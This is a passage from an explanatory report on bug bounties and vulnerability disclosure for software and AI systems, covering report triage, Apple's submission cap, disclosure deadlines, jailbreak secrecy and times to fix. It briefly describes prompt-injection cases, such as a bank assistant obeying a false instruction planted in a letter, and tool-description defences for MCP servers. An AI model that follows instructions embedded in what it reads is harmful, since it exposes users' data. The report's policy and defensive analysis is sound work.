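A finder has to pass an identity check only once. A verified person can still send a hundred bad reports, but the check stops her from opening a new account after a ban. Bugcrowd and HackerOne require it for managed bounties but not for unpaid disclosure programs, so a finder who can't or won't identify herself can still report to a company that has an unpaid channel on either platform. Reputation thresholds are harder on newcomers. The Node.js project, which makes software for running web applications, blocks submissions from people who have no record on HackerOne. This rule would have shut out the few unusually productive newcomers in the study of Google's rewards.

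A working demonstration is a better test because it depends on the report, not on who sent it. AI-assisted finders can also pass it. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes a tool called XBOW that reported 285 vulnerabilities and confirmed them with conventional checks, not a language model. But strictly requiring a demonstration can exclude real flaws. The security company GitGuardian found that reviewers had dismissed its reports of leaked private keys because it would not prove the danger by using the keys, which would have been an attack. With AI systems, a demonstration may also fail on a second run. GitHub excludes some AI flaws even when there is proof. For example, it excludes unexpected output from a language model that processes untrusted input, on the grounds that the user chose to supply the input.

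Automated triage requires no extra work from finders. HackerOne says its AI agents now handle close to half of all reports, closing clear spam and duplicates as accurately as its staff do. If total volume is 2.3 times last year's, the staff still have about 15% more reports to read. In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, which suggests a platform can shorten the wait for serious reports even while volume rises. But these are the company's own numbers, and they exclude old reports that are still waiting.

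The most serious error an AI agent can make when screening reports is to close a valid one. The software company Elastic has historically received 600 to 850 reports a year, and Kakavas writes in *Agents vs. agents* that its AI agent checks each one for $2 and agrees with human reviewers 85% of the time. At that rate, the agent and the reviewers would disagree on roughly 90 to 130 reports a year. Letting bad reports through wastes some staff time, but if the agent closes a valid one, Elastic may not learn of the mistake until an attacker uses the flaw. HackerOne sends a closed report back to a person if the finder comments on it, which should catch some of these errors.

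### Apple's cap on open reports

In June 2026, Apple limited how many reports one researcher could have open at once. Apple told the Financial Times that someone who reaches the limit must either wait 30 days to file again or ask for a higher quota, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*.

The cap soon stopped Bynario, a seven-person Italian startup with real findings, from reporting a flaw that it said would give an attacker full control of a Mac. Its chief executive, Alfredo Pesoli, put the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Bynario had sent Apple eight reports in 2025, and in 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) says Bynario had sent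 five reports that year when it hit the limit, while Sims says the quota at first blocked those five.

Apple later contacted Bynario and fixed the flaw on 27 July. The cap began in June, so it can't have delayed the report by more than about eight weeks. MITRE's official entry, *CVE-2026-43760* (2026), also describes the flaw in milder terms than Bynario did: an app "may be able to access user-sensitive data". Even so, for part of that time Apple could not work on a serious flaw that its finder wanted to report. TechRepublic's *Apple Patches Mac Screen Sharing Flaw That Could Bypass Authentication* (2026) reported that on 6 August Apple issued a rare update for a single flaw, also credited to Pesoli. It isn't clear whether the cap had delayed the report of that flaw too.

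A cap like Apple's limits the number of reports regardless of their quality. A small firm with 50 real bugs reaches it quickly, and a spammer may avoid it by opening several accounts. Bugcrowd's version limits only accounts with a poor record, so it would probably have spared a firm with a history of valid reports. Apple could also exempt serious flaws that come with a working demonstration. The flaws Bynario found were in ordinary software, but an AI company with the same kind of cap would have the same problem when a tester found many prompt injections at once.

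### A model of entry costs

In *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), Oyama, Kamba and Ota study whether such rules benefit the software company. They add two costs to Gal-Or and colleagues' model of the race between researchers and attackers. Researchers face an entry cost, such as the effort of producing a demonstration, and join only if they expect to earn at least that much. Attackers don't use the platform, so this cost doesn't deter them. The second cost is what the company pays to check reports.

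The company's cost, apart from terms that don't change, is

K × (A × L + E × B) + β × S

As in the earlier model, *K* is the chance that a severe flaw remains, *L* is the loss from a breach and *B* is the bounty. *A* is the chance that attackers find the flaw first, and *E* is the chance that expert researchers do. *S* is the researchers' total search effort, and *β* is the triage burden that each unit of effort creates. A higher entry cost raises *A* and lowers *E* and *S*.

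The base case has ten attackers, a 50% chance that a severe flaw remains, and, in arbitrary units, a breach loss of 30 and a bounty of 20.46. When the entry cost rises from 0.1285 to 0.1750, the number of researchers falls from 25.8 to 8.8. The paper's figures imply that attackers' chance of being first rises from about 58% to 81%.

| Triage burden (β) | Company's cost before | Company's cost after | Change |
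|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

In the top row, expected breach damage rises by about 3.56 and the company saves about 2.39 in bounties, so it loses 1.18 overall. Total search effort falls by 5.57 units, from 9.25 to 3.68. Dividing the loss by this drop in effort gives the break-even triage burden, about 0.211. If the triage burden is higher than this, the company saves more on triage than it loses elsewhere. The break-even figure can't be converted directly into dollars per report.

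With fewer rivals, each remaining researcher searches about 17% harder, and her chance of being first to find a severe flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. But because there are only nine researchers instead of 26, the group's chance of finding one falls from about 44% to 20%. A platform that tracks success per researcher could therefore conclude that its new rule was working while its customers became less safe.

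These results assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. If it resets the bounty to suit the new rules, the entry cost never saves it money in the base case. A company that wants fewer researchers can offer a smaller bounty, so it doesn't need the platform to deter them. At a triage burden of 0.2, a company that resets its bounty raises it from 17.34 to 19.67, but the number of researchers still falls from 15.0 to 6.3 and the company's total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99. The main exception is when so many people would search for free that the company can't reduce their number by cutting the bounty.

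The more a company would lose from a breach, the heavier its triage burden must be before the barrier benefits it. The break-even burden is 0.118 when the loss from a breach is 10 and 0.849 when the loss is 100. In the second case, however, the old bounty no longer attracts any researchers after the entry cost rises, so the barrier helps only because triage has become so expensive that having no program would be cheaper.

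Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that a company can apply. A rule has helped if it saves more in triage and bounties than the loss from one breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. If a cap saves $50,000 and reduces those reports by two, it has helped as long as a breach costs less than $25,000. If a breach costs more, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might never have found those two flaws. Waiting for breach data is slow, because the company would need to observe about 112 events to detect the rise in breaches, compared with 13 to detect the drop in reports.

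The model's largest gap, as Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, is that it has no low-quality reports. In the model, everyone the entry cost deters is a genuine expert, and every report costs the same to check. This omits the benefit platforms wanted from their rules, which was to keep out people who send guesses. Attackers are also unusually successful in the base case. With more plausible values for what attackers gain from a flaw, the break-even burden falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, so a barrier helps more companies. Finally, both sides in the model look for the same flaws, which the rediscovery evidence suggests is only partly true.

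As a rough illustration, suppose that six of the 120 weekly reports in the opening example are real, and that a barrier removes enough junk to eliminate the wait but also deters one of the six honest finders. If attackers find each flaw at an average rate of once a year, they have a 63% chance of finding the unreported flaw within a year. Without the barrier, they have about a 4% chance of finding each of the six real flaws during a two-week wait, or 0.23 flaws on average, so the barrier does more harm than good. Once the wait passes about six weeks, which happens after 30 weeks in the example, the barrier does less harm than the queue. A filter that removed the same junk without deterring anyone would be better at any point, provided that it rarely rejected genuine reports. Oyama and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

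### Paying for proof

A company can also discourage guesses by paying only for verified findings. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate the cost of generating a suspected bug in ordinary software from the cost of checking it. In their accounting, the cost of a validated finding is the total spent on both, divided by the number of suspected bugs that turn out to be real. Pesoli runs Bynario and Cavallaro is affiliated with it, so they have an interest in how companies treat AI-assisted reports.

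Suppose an AI tool generates 1,000 suspected bugs for $2 each, and an expert who charges $100 an hour needs an hour to check each one. If 5% are real, each real bug costs $2,040 to find and verify, of which only $40 is for generation. A finder who submits all 1,000 unchecked leaves the company to spend $100,000 on checking, while one who checks first sends only the 50 real bugs. It therefore makes sense for the company to pay nothing for unchecked reports and considerably more for verified bugs.

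ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reported that Google had changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favor quality and real-world impact over volume. OpenAI's 15% bonus for high-quality reports has a similar purpose. Google received more high-merit reports after it raised its rewards in 2024, but that was before the surge in AI-written reports. Nobody has shown that such bonuses discourage junk reports, which take almost no effort to send.

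Paying for proof can also delay reports. A finder who is fairly sure of a flaw may spend a week confirming it before she tells anyone. The company could let her reserve her place as the first to report it by sending a short notice, then the proof within a few days. But with cheap AI tools, people would reserve places for hundreds of bugs they had only guessed at. Bugcrowd already punishes a version of this, in which automated accounts claim common types of flaw as soon as a program opens, without showing any impact. A refundable deposit on each reservation might reduce the guessing.

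For open-source software, fixes may now be scarcer than findings. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source projects, because the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Google's open-source program refuses most bug reports, but Google still pays for patches. Patches also need checking. TechRadar reported a test by the security company 1Password in which about half of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the original flaw. Outsiders can't patch a model that runs on a company's own servers, so for flaws in AI systems, the most useful thing to pay extra for may be a set of test inputs that engineers can rerun after each change.

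## Secrecy periods, publication deadlines and warnings to other developers

After a company confirms a report, it has to settle with the finder how long the flaw stays secret. The finder could publish immediately, which warns users and attackers at the same time. She could wait until the company says it is ready, however long that takes. Or she could give the company a deadline and publish on that date, whether or not the flaw has been fixed.

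### The economic argument for a deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu make the standard case for deadlines in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), using a mathematical model of disclosure for ordinary software. A public body such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays the whole cost of working faster but bears only part of the harm that attacks do to its users, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone. A shorter secrecy period makes waiting more expensive for the vendor, because attacks increase once the flaw is public.

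In an invented example, a secret flaw causes an average of $10,000 of harm a day and a published one causes $50,000. The company bears a fifth of the harm in both cases. At its normal pace, it would finish a fix on day 90. It could finish on day 60 for an extra $100,000, or on day 30 for an extra $700,000.

| When the finder publishes | When the company chooses to finish | Total harm | Harm plus extra engineering |
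|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Day 60 | $3.0 million | $3.1 million |
| Day 30 | Day 60 | $1.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $0.6 million | $0.7 million |
| Only after the fix | Day 90 | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |

If the finder promises to stay silent until the fix, finishing a month early costs the company $100,000 and saves it only $60,000, so it takes the full 90 days. With a 60-day deadline, taking the extra month would cost it $300,000, so it finishes on time and attackers never read about an unfixed flaw. A 30-day deadline backfires because the company would rather accept a month of heavier attacks than spend another $600,000 to avoid them, and its users suffer most of the damage.

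Arora, Telang and Xu also find that giving a vendor more time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching a feature off, the best deadline is shorter, although earlier publication can then hurt users who have no such option. With AI systems, whether people can protect themselves depends on the flaw. A business that learns of a prompt injection can disconnect its assistant from email the same afternoon, but the potential victims of a jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen can't use the information to protect themselves.

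### Brokers who control the secret

Finders sometimes sell a flaw to a broker, who decides who hears about it first. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) uses a model to compare two ways of handling flaws in ordinary software. CERT took reports from volunteers and warned everybody for free, while companies such as iDefense paid finders and warned their own subscribers. In the model, a broker that has protected its subscribers can either release the flaw responsibly or leak it to the public without safeguards.

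Leaking flaws is profitable for a broker because it makes a subscription more valuable. Suppose the finder and the attackers each have a 50% chance of discovering the flaw at some point during the software's life, with every date equally likely. The finder discovers it first 37.5% of the time. If the broker leaks every flaw it buys, a subscription prevents an attack in all of those cases. If it never leaks, a subscription helps only in the 12.5% of cases where attackers would have found the flaw later on their own, so leaking triples what a subscriber should be willing to pay.

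Kannan and Telang conclude that a leaking broker almost always leaves users worse off than the unpaid system, even when nobody would report a flaw without payment. If regulators forbid leaks, the broker beats the unpaid system only when volunteers are scarce, because its fees still keep many users from getting the warnings. The best arrangement in the model is a publicly funded body that pays finders and warns everyone for free. The model considers only one flaw and a monopoly broker, and it leaves out publication deadlines. But it suggests checking whether anyone pays to hear about flaws before developers fix them when bounty platforms, such as 0DIN, buy flaws in other companies' AI models.

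### Evidence that publication speeds up fixes

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records of ordinary software from CERT and SecurityFocus to test how publishing a flaw affects when vendors patch it. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For example, if the daily chance of a patch is 1% for a secret flaw and 2.5% for a public one, the chance that a patch has been released reaches 50% after 69 days for the secret flaw and 28 days for the public one. Open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones.

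The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) dates the data to 2001–2003, before most companies ran bounties. People may also have been more willing to publish flaws that were easy to fix, which could explain part of the effect.

A more recent study by the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, which sold tools for deciding what to patch, suggests the opposite. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reported that, across 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, releasing attack code before a patch existed did not create a sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem. It did help attackers, who began exploiting the vulnerabilities an average of 98 days earlier, according to Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*. The study covered working attack code, whereas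 Arora and colleagues studied publication of any kind. A finder who announces a flaw without a working attack may therefore put some of the same pressure on the vendor while giving attackers less help.

Neither study isolates the effect of threatening to publish, which is what a deadline relies on. The best-known deadline is that of Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for serious flaws in widely used software, including competitors' products, since 2014. It gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. In January 2020, Project Zero said that vendors were fixing 97.7% of its reports within the deadline, whereas some had previously taken more than six months. It later said that the average time to a fix had fallen from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021.

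These are Google's own figures, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. Vendors were also getting faster for other reasons, such as automatic updates. A report from a famous Google team also gets attention that the same report from a student might not. Still, a 97.7% success rate shows that large software companies can usually meet a 90-day deadline when somebody enforces it.

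Under Project Zero's July 2025 policy, a vendor that fixes a flaw within 90 days gets another 30 days before the team publishes technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes, although it can allow 14 more days when a patch is nearly ready. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The policy also added a trial in which Project Zero announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product it affects and when the deadline expires. The announcement omits technical details and is mainly meant to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, so that they can prepare to pass on the fix. A company whose travel assistant runs on a rented model could benefit from a similar notice.

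### Counting attacker-days

One way to weigh secrecy against publication is to count attacker-days, the days on which attackers know about a flaw that the company hasn't fixed. For example, a finder could keep a flaw secret until the company fixes it on day 90 (option A), or publish it on day 30, which makes the company hurry and fix it on day 60 (option B). The last column shows option C, in which the company meets a 60-day deadline, so nobody publishes before the fix.

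| Chance that attackers rediscover the flaw within 90 days | A: secret until a fix on day 90 | B: published on day 30, fixed on day 60 | C: secret until a fix on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 31 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 55 | 39 | 29 |

If attackers rediscover a flaw at a constant rate λ per day, the expected number of attacker-days during *T* days of secrecy is

T − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λ

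For a 10% chance over 90 days, λ is about 0.00117, which gives 4.6 attacker-days for option A. Option B has a small number of expected attacker-days during the first 30 days of secrecy, plus 30 certain attacker-days between publication and the fix.

Publishing early is better than secrecy only if attackers would probably have found the flaw soon anyway. The two options are equally good when the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is about 66%. At RAND's figure of under 1% for ordinary software exploits, secrecy would be much better, but jailbreaks may be easier to rediscover and so could be nearer the bottom row.

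Option C is best in every row, but it works only if companies usually meet the deadline. If the company misses it and finishes the fix on day 90, the finder's publication adds 30 attacker-days. With a 10% chance of rediscovery, a 60-day deadline does more harm than open-ended secrecy if companies miss it more than about 8% of the time. With a 1% chance of rediscovery, that threshold falls below 1%. Vendors missed Project Zero's 90-day deadline about 2% of the time. By this measure, a strict deadline makes sense for flaws that attackers have a fair chance of finding and is harder to justify for very obscure ones.

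The calculation assumes that every attacker learns of the flaw at publication and that the fix protects all users immediately. The second assumption is reasonable for a model on the company's own servers but not for software that users have to update. The calculation also counts a day when one criminal knows the flaw the same as a day when thousands do, which makes early publication look better than it should. But it leaves out users who protect themselves after reading the announcement. In the bottom row, if half the users did so on day 30, that half's exposure under option B would fall from 39 days to 9.

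For software that users install themselves, a fix can also reveal the flaw, since attackers can study what the update changed. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models this as a game between vendors, users and a hacker, and finds that disclosing a flaw by releasing an update can be the best policy only when it takes the hacker little effort to search for undisclosed flaws. A company that changes a model on its own servers doesn't have to give attackers an update to study, so this reason for delay mostly doesn't apply.

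### When AI companies let finders publish

The largest AI companies have very different rules about publication.

| Program | When the finder may publish | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security vulnerabilities | When OpenAI authorizes it | None; OpenAI aims for 90 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology bounty | A nondisclosure agreement applies | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | With Anthropic's express consent | None |
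| Google, reward programs | After reasonable notice to Google | Left to the finder |

OpenAI's 90-day period is a target for its own staff. A finder who has heard nothing by day 91 still needs permission to publish, so the rule puts less pressure on the company than Project Zero's deadline would. OpenAI also says that people who report a security incident through its encrypted form must share the information "unconditionally". It doesn't define the word, but a finder could reasonably read it to mean that she can't attach a publication date to her report.

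The biology bounties are much stricter. For the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI put all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic lets participants say that its program exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not reveal the test questions, the models, other participants' names, details of the safeguards, or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already resolved. Anthropic, however, has an indefinite right to publish whatever participants submit.

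Google has taken nearly the opposite position since at least 2024, when it summed up its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence" and confirmed that the policy applied to generative AI. To earn a reward, a finder has to give Google "reasonable notice" to fix the flaw before she publishes. After that, Google says it doesn't try to control what she discloses or how, and its staff often comment on drafts. But "reasonable" is vague, so a finder who thinks 45 days is enough may not learn that Google disagrees until it refuses to pay her.

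Google will go further and automatically publish some reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026. A report qualifies if it earned $10,000 or more from the Google & Alphabet reward program and wasn't part of a special event or grant that might involve unreleased products. Google will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after paying the reward and notifying the researcher. Researchers can stay anonymous and can propose edits before publication, for example to remove private data. Google expects the first reports to appear in early 2027.

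This should help other researchers, who can study what a successful report looks like, but it doesn't work as a deadline. The 30 days start when Google fixes the flaw, so an unfixed flaw stays off the public list however long Google takes. The $10,000 threshold will also exclude many serious flaws, since Google's average payment for a high or critical bug in late 2024 was about $7,600. The announcement doesn't mention Google's separate reward program for AI products, so the list may not include most AI flaws. Chrome's program already publishes all reported security vulnerabilities after a delay.

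Academics outside these programs have often published without mentioning any warning to the developer. For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on language model attacks and defenses. They searched each paper for words such as "disclose" and "contact" and found that none declared coordinated disclosure. About half of the papers did not discuss ethics at all.

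Some of the researchers may have warned a company without saying so. Many also attacked models they had trained themselves, or old public ones such as BERT, for which a private warning would achieve little. But Lent and colleagues found the same lack of reported warnings in papers about newer commercial models, including OpenAI's. Their sample leaves out papers that hadn't been peer-reviewed, and much of the work on attacks first appears in such papers.

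### Keeping dangerous jailbreaks secret permanently

OpenAI and Anthropic have a reasonable case for never publishing the details of a biology jailbreak. A browser bug is of limited use to criminals once most people have updated their browsers, but a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on a competitor's model, or on downloaded weights that nobody can update. A reader might also find a variation that gets past the block if it depends on recognizing a particular method. Publication does little to help potential victims protect themselves, so the usual reason for telling the public is much weaker.

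The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the fix. If Anthropic announced that it had blocked a universal jailbreak, independent researchers could not rerun the jailbreak, and the participant who found it could not publish evidence that it still worked. Customers comparing how fast companies respond have to rely on what each company reports. The incentive problem in Arora, Telang and Xu's model also returns, since a company that bears only part of the harm has no deadline for acting. Reputation and regulation may still push it to act quickly, and these companies did choose to pay for the reports.

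Lent and colleagues note that the wider cybersecurity community has largely rejected relying on secrecy for protection, because secrets are hard to keep and create false confidence. This argument is stronger against keeping a flaw secret instead of fixing it than against keeping it secret after it is fixed. It is also less persuasive when the secret is a working way to get instructions for a biological weapon than when it is a flaw in a web form.

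Companies could publish facts about a jailbreak without publishing the jailbreak itself. The summary might give the date of the report, the models affected, how many test questions those models answered, the date of each mitigation and the success rate on a later retest. An outside body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could hold the prompt and confirm the result. A deadline could apply to this summary, so on day 90 the public would learn that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company had not yet blocked it. Attackers would learn this too, and some would search harder. But knowing that a jailbreak exists helps them far less than having one, so the extra pressure on the company probably justifies the risk.

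### When several developers share a flaw

Secrecy is harder to manage when a flaw affects several companies. Suppose a finder tells four AI developers about a jailbreak on the same day, and they need 10, 20, 45 and 90 days to block it. If the fastest company publishes the details on day 10, anyone can use the jailbreak against the other three companies' models for another 10, 35 and 80 days. If everyone waits for the slowest company, publication exposes nobody, but the finder has to keep quiet for 90 days for the sake of one developer. A shared publication date of day 45 would expose only the slowest company, which would have a strong reason to work faster.

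Telling every developer on the same day is simplest and probably fairest. But a finder who wants all four fixes ready together would do better to tell the slowest developer first, if she can guess who that is. She might also tell companies that host their models before those that have released weights, because only a host can protect all its users. Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. If each company has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw, the risk is about 8% with four companies and 22% with twelve.

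Anthropic's nondisclosure terms forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the program without consent, which on a plain reading includes telling OpenAI that the same jailbreak works on its models. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement also covers findings. A researcher who discovers a universal biology jailbreak in one of these programs may therefore need permission before warning anyone else, although a warning about such a flaw could matter more than most. The companies could pass on the warning themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, said in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but outsiders can't see how often or how quickly they do so.

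Longpre and more than 30 co-authors proposed a more open arrangement in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They asked researchers to write standardized flaw reports and follow shared rules of engagement, and asked companies to run broad disclosure programs with a safe harbor. They also called for a coordination center that would send reports of shared flaws to every affected developer and help decide when to publish.

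FLARE-AI, released in 2026, builds part of that system. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had from seven fields, in OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, at MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems. Someone reporting a flaw to several organizations therefore has to fill in several quite different forms. Eight of the 12 systems had some process for sharing reports with other organizations. Only two forms, from CERT/CC and Google, included a question about whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to, although the people who receive reports said they needed this information to decide what to handle first. A company that doesn't ask may not learn of a planned publication until the post appears.

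FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one that has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports involving such material are sent elsewhere, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The answers determine which later questions appear. The reporter can download the finished report and handle it herself, or have the system send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. The system suggests recipients based on the models she named, and formats reports so that the recipients' software can process them automatically. It does not keep a central copy, because that would attract thieves.

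Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between June and August 2025. Some security researchers tested prototypes of the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team changed the form in response. These sessions tested whether people could use the form, not whether it makes companies respond sooner. The team left reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. A single form should save the finder several hours, but four developers who receive her report at the same time still have to agree on a publication date. Sending reports to more recipients also creates more chances for leaks.

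### Legal deadlines for telling the authorities

Private agreements on secrecy don't override a legal duty to notify. The most important new deadlines in Europe come from the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available. Severe security incidents have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. These rules also apply to products already on sale.

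A researcher's report starts the 24-hour period only if there is also reliable evidence of malicious exploitation. The act therefore doesn't change the ordinary embargo. It doesn't set a date for the fix or require manufacturers to publish technical details, although they must tell affected users about exploited vulnerabilities and what users can do about them. In exceptional cases, the response team that receives a notification can delay passing it to other countries, for instance while a coordinated disclosure is under way.

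The act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU and any remote processing they depend on. A phone app with a built-in AI assistant would normally qualify, and so might the servers that run its model if the manufacturer is responsible for them. A chatbot that people use only through a website is more likely to count as a service, which other EU cybersecurity rules may cover. Developers who release model weights for free and don't make money from them are largely exempt.

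Even for a product that the act covers, it is unclear whether a jailbreak would count as an exploited vulnerability. A prompt injection that steals a customer's email fits that idea fairly well. But the act defines active exploitation as a malicious actor using a flaw in a system without the permission of the system's owner. A user who gets a chatbot to write dangerous instructions in his own account is misusing a service he is allowed to access, so a company could plausibly argue that the definition excludes him.

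Other laws target AI more directly, but most of their deadlines start when harm occurs, not when somebody finds a flaw. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, with shorter limits for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. The act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under all of these laws, a company that receives a private report of a universal jailbreak can usually keep it secret from the authorities indefinitely if there is no sign that anyone has used it to cause harm.

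## How long AI flaws take to fix

A publication deadline gives a company a reason to hurry, but engineers still have to work out what to change. In an AI system, that may be one line of code or the model itself. Companies also use "fixed" for several different events, so times to fix often can't be compared across products.

### When to stop the clock

Someone who reports a flaw may get an automatic reply within a minute and confirmation that the flaw is real the following week, but wait two months for a fix she can test. All five periods in the table start when she sends her report.

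| Clock | Stops when | Why it can look too short |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | The company replies | An automatic email counts as a reply |
| Triage | The company decides whether the report is valid, new and serious | Wrongly closing a valid report also stops the clock |
| First mitigation | The flaw becomes harder to use or less damaging | The mitigation may stop only the example in the report |
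| Full fix | The cause is gone | Engineers may have written the fix but not released it |
| Arrival at users | People are running the fixed version | The figure may cover only people who update automatically |

In the first section's example of an email assistant, the full fix took 67 days. If a business ran its own copy and took another 30 days to install the redesign, its customers waited 97 days for the full fix.

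The delay between a patch's release and its installation matters most for software that people install. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence on ordinary software and on flaws found with AI tools, cites a measurement of 8.4 million vulnerable computers. Half had the patch after 27 days if updates installed silently, and after 41 days if users had to act. A patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of company computers.

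### What slows each remedy

Many AI products depend on open-source libraries, which are shared code that other people maintain. When maintainers fix a flaw in a library, they publish a new version, which each product then has to adopt. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) measured both steps for language model projects. Maintainers published 28% of the fixed versions after the flaw was public, a median of 25 days later. Developers who updated their projects did so a median of 11 days after the new version came out. Updates became less frequent after about 100 days, so a project not updated in the first few months may stay exposed for much longer.

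Patches tend to be larger when an attack passes through the model's own output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that correct patches for such flaws changed a median of 43 lines of code, compared with 14 for other flaws in language model software. The extra changes were all in code that handles the model. Existing repair methods fixed only about a quarter of these flaws, a lower share than for conventional software. Longer patches require more review and testing, though the time to fix a flaw doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the patch's length.

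A developer can limit what the AI system is allowed to do instead of correcting the faulty code, for instance by making the email assistant ask before it sends anything. Engineers can often make such a change in a day because it doesn't change the model. Any delay is more likely to come from the people who have to approve it. If customers pay for an assistant because it books flights without asking, its maker will be reluctant to add a confirmation screen.

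This may be one reason developers seem to choose other remedies more often. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 repairs to Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that give AI models tools such as file access or web search. Only three repairs removed a feature, and two moved risky code into an isolated environment. In the other 36, developers rewrote the code more safely or cleaned up the inputs, and the average repair changed about 204 lines. Unlike these repairs, limiting permissions also reduces the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

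Developers can write a new filter in hours, but they also need to check that it lets harmless requests through. If a chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of them will block 10,000 a day. The prototype of Anthropic's classifiers blocked too many harmless requests.

Shi and colleagues tested a related stopgap that leaves the faulty server unchanged. They added security warnings to the descriptions of its tools and asked the model to reconsider each tool use. In a test of GPT-4o with 792 attack prompts, the share that succeeded at least once fell from 64% to 0.13% (one prompt). A business could use something like this while it waits for a patch. But the researchers built the attacks themselves, and the results don't show how often the warnings interfered with legitimate work. Even warnings about the wrong kind of flaw cut the success rate to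 13% before the model reconsidered its tool use, so part of the benefit may come from making the model more cautious in general.

To fix a flaw by retraining the model, the developer has to collect examples, train on them, and check that the model still does everything else well. A model that has learned to refuse a biology jailbreak might also refuse to help with biology homework. The developer may prefer to include the change in a planned release. If releases come every eight weeks and reports arrive at random, the next release is four weeks away on average, and a fix that isn't ready by then takes longer. No AI company appears to have published how long it takes to get from a report to a retrained model.

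A business that rents a model can't retrain it and has to wait for the developer to do it. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* lists retraining and coordination with vendors among the reasons harder AI flaws take longer to fix. Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a customer's systems and report what they find.

A company may leave a flaw unfixed because it accepts the risk, thinks the model is behaving as intended, or has no remedy. A quick refusal with an explanation is more useful to the finder than silence, since she can then ask to publish the flaw so that users can protect themselves. But if the company records both refusals and fixes as "closed", its average time to close a report can fall simply because it rejects more reports.

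### Why variants can still work after a fix

Suppose a bank's AI assistant reveals account details when it reads a letter containing a certain false instruction. Someone reports the flaw, and the bank adds a filter for the phrase in the report. The original letter now fails every time, but a letter that makes the same demand in different words may still work, because the assistant still follows instructions it reads in letters.

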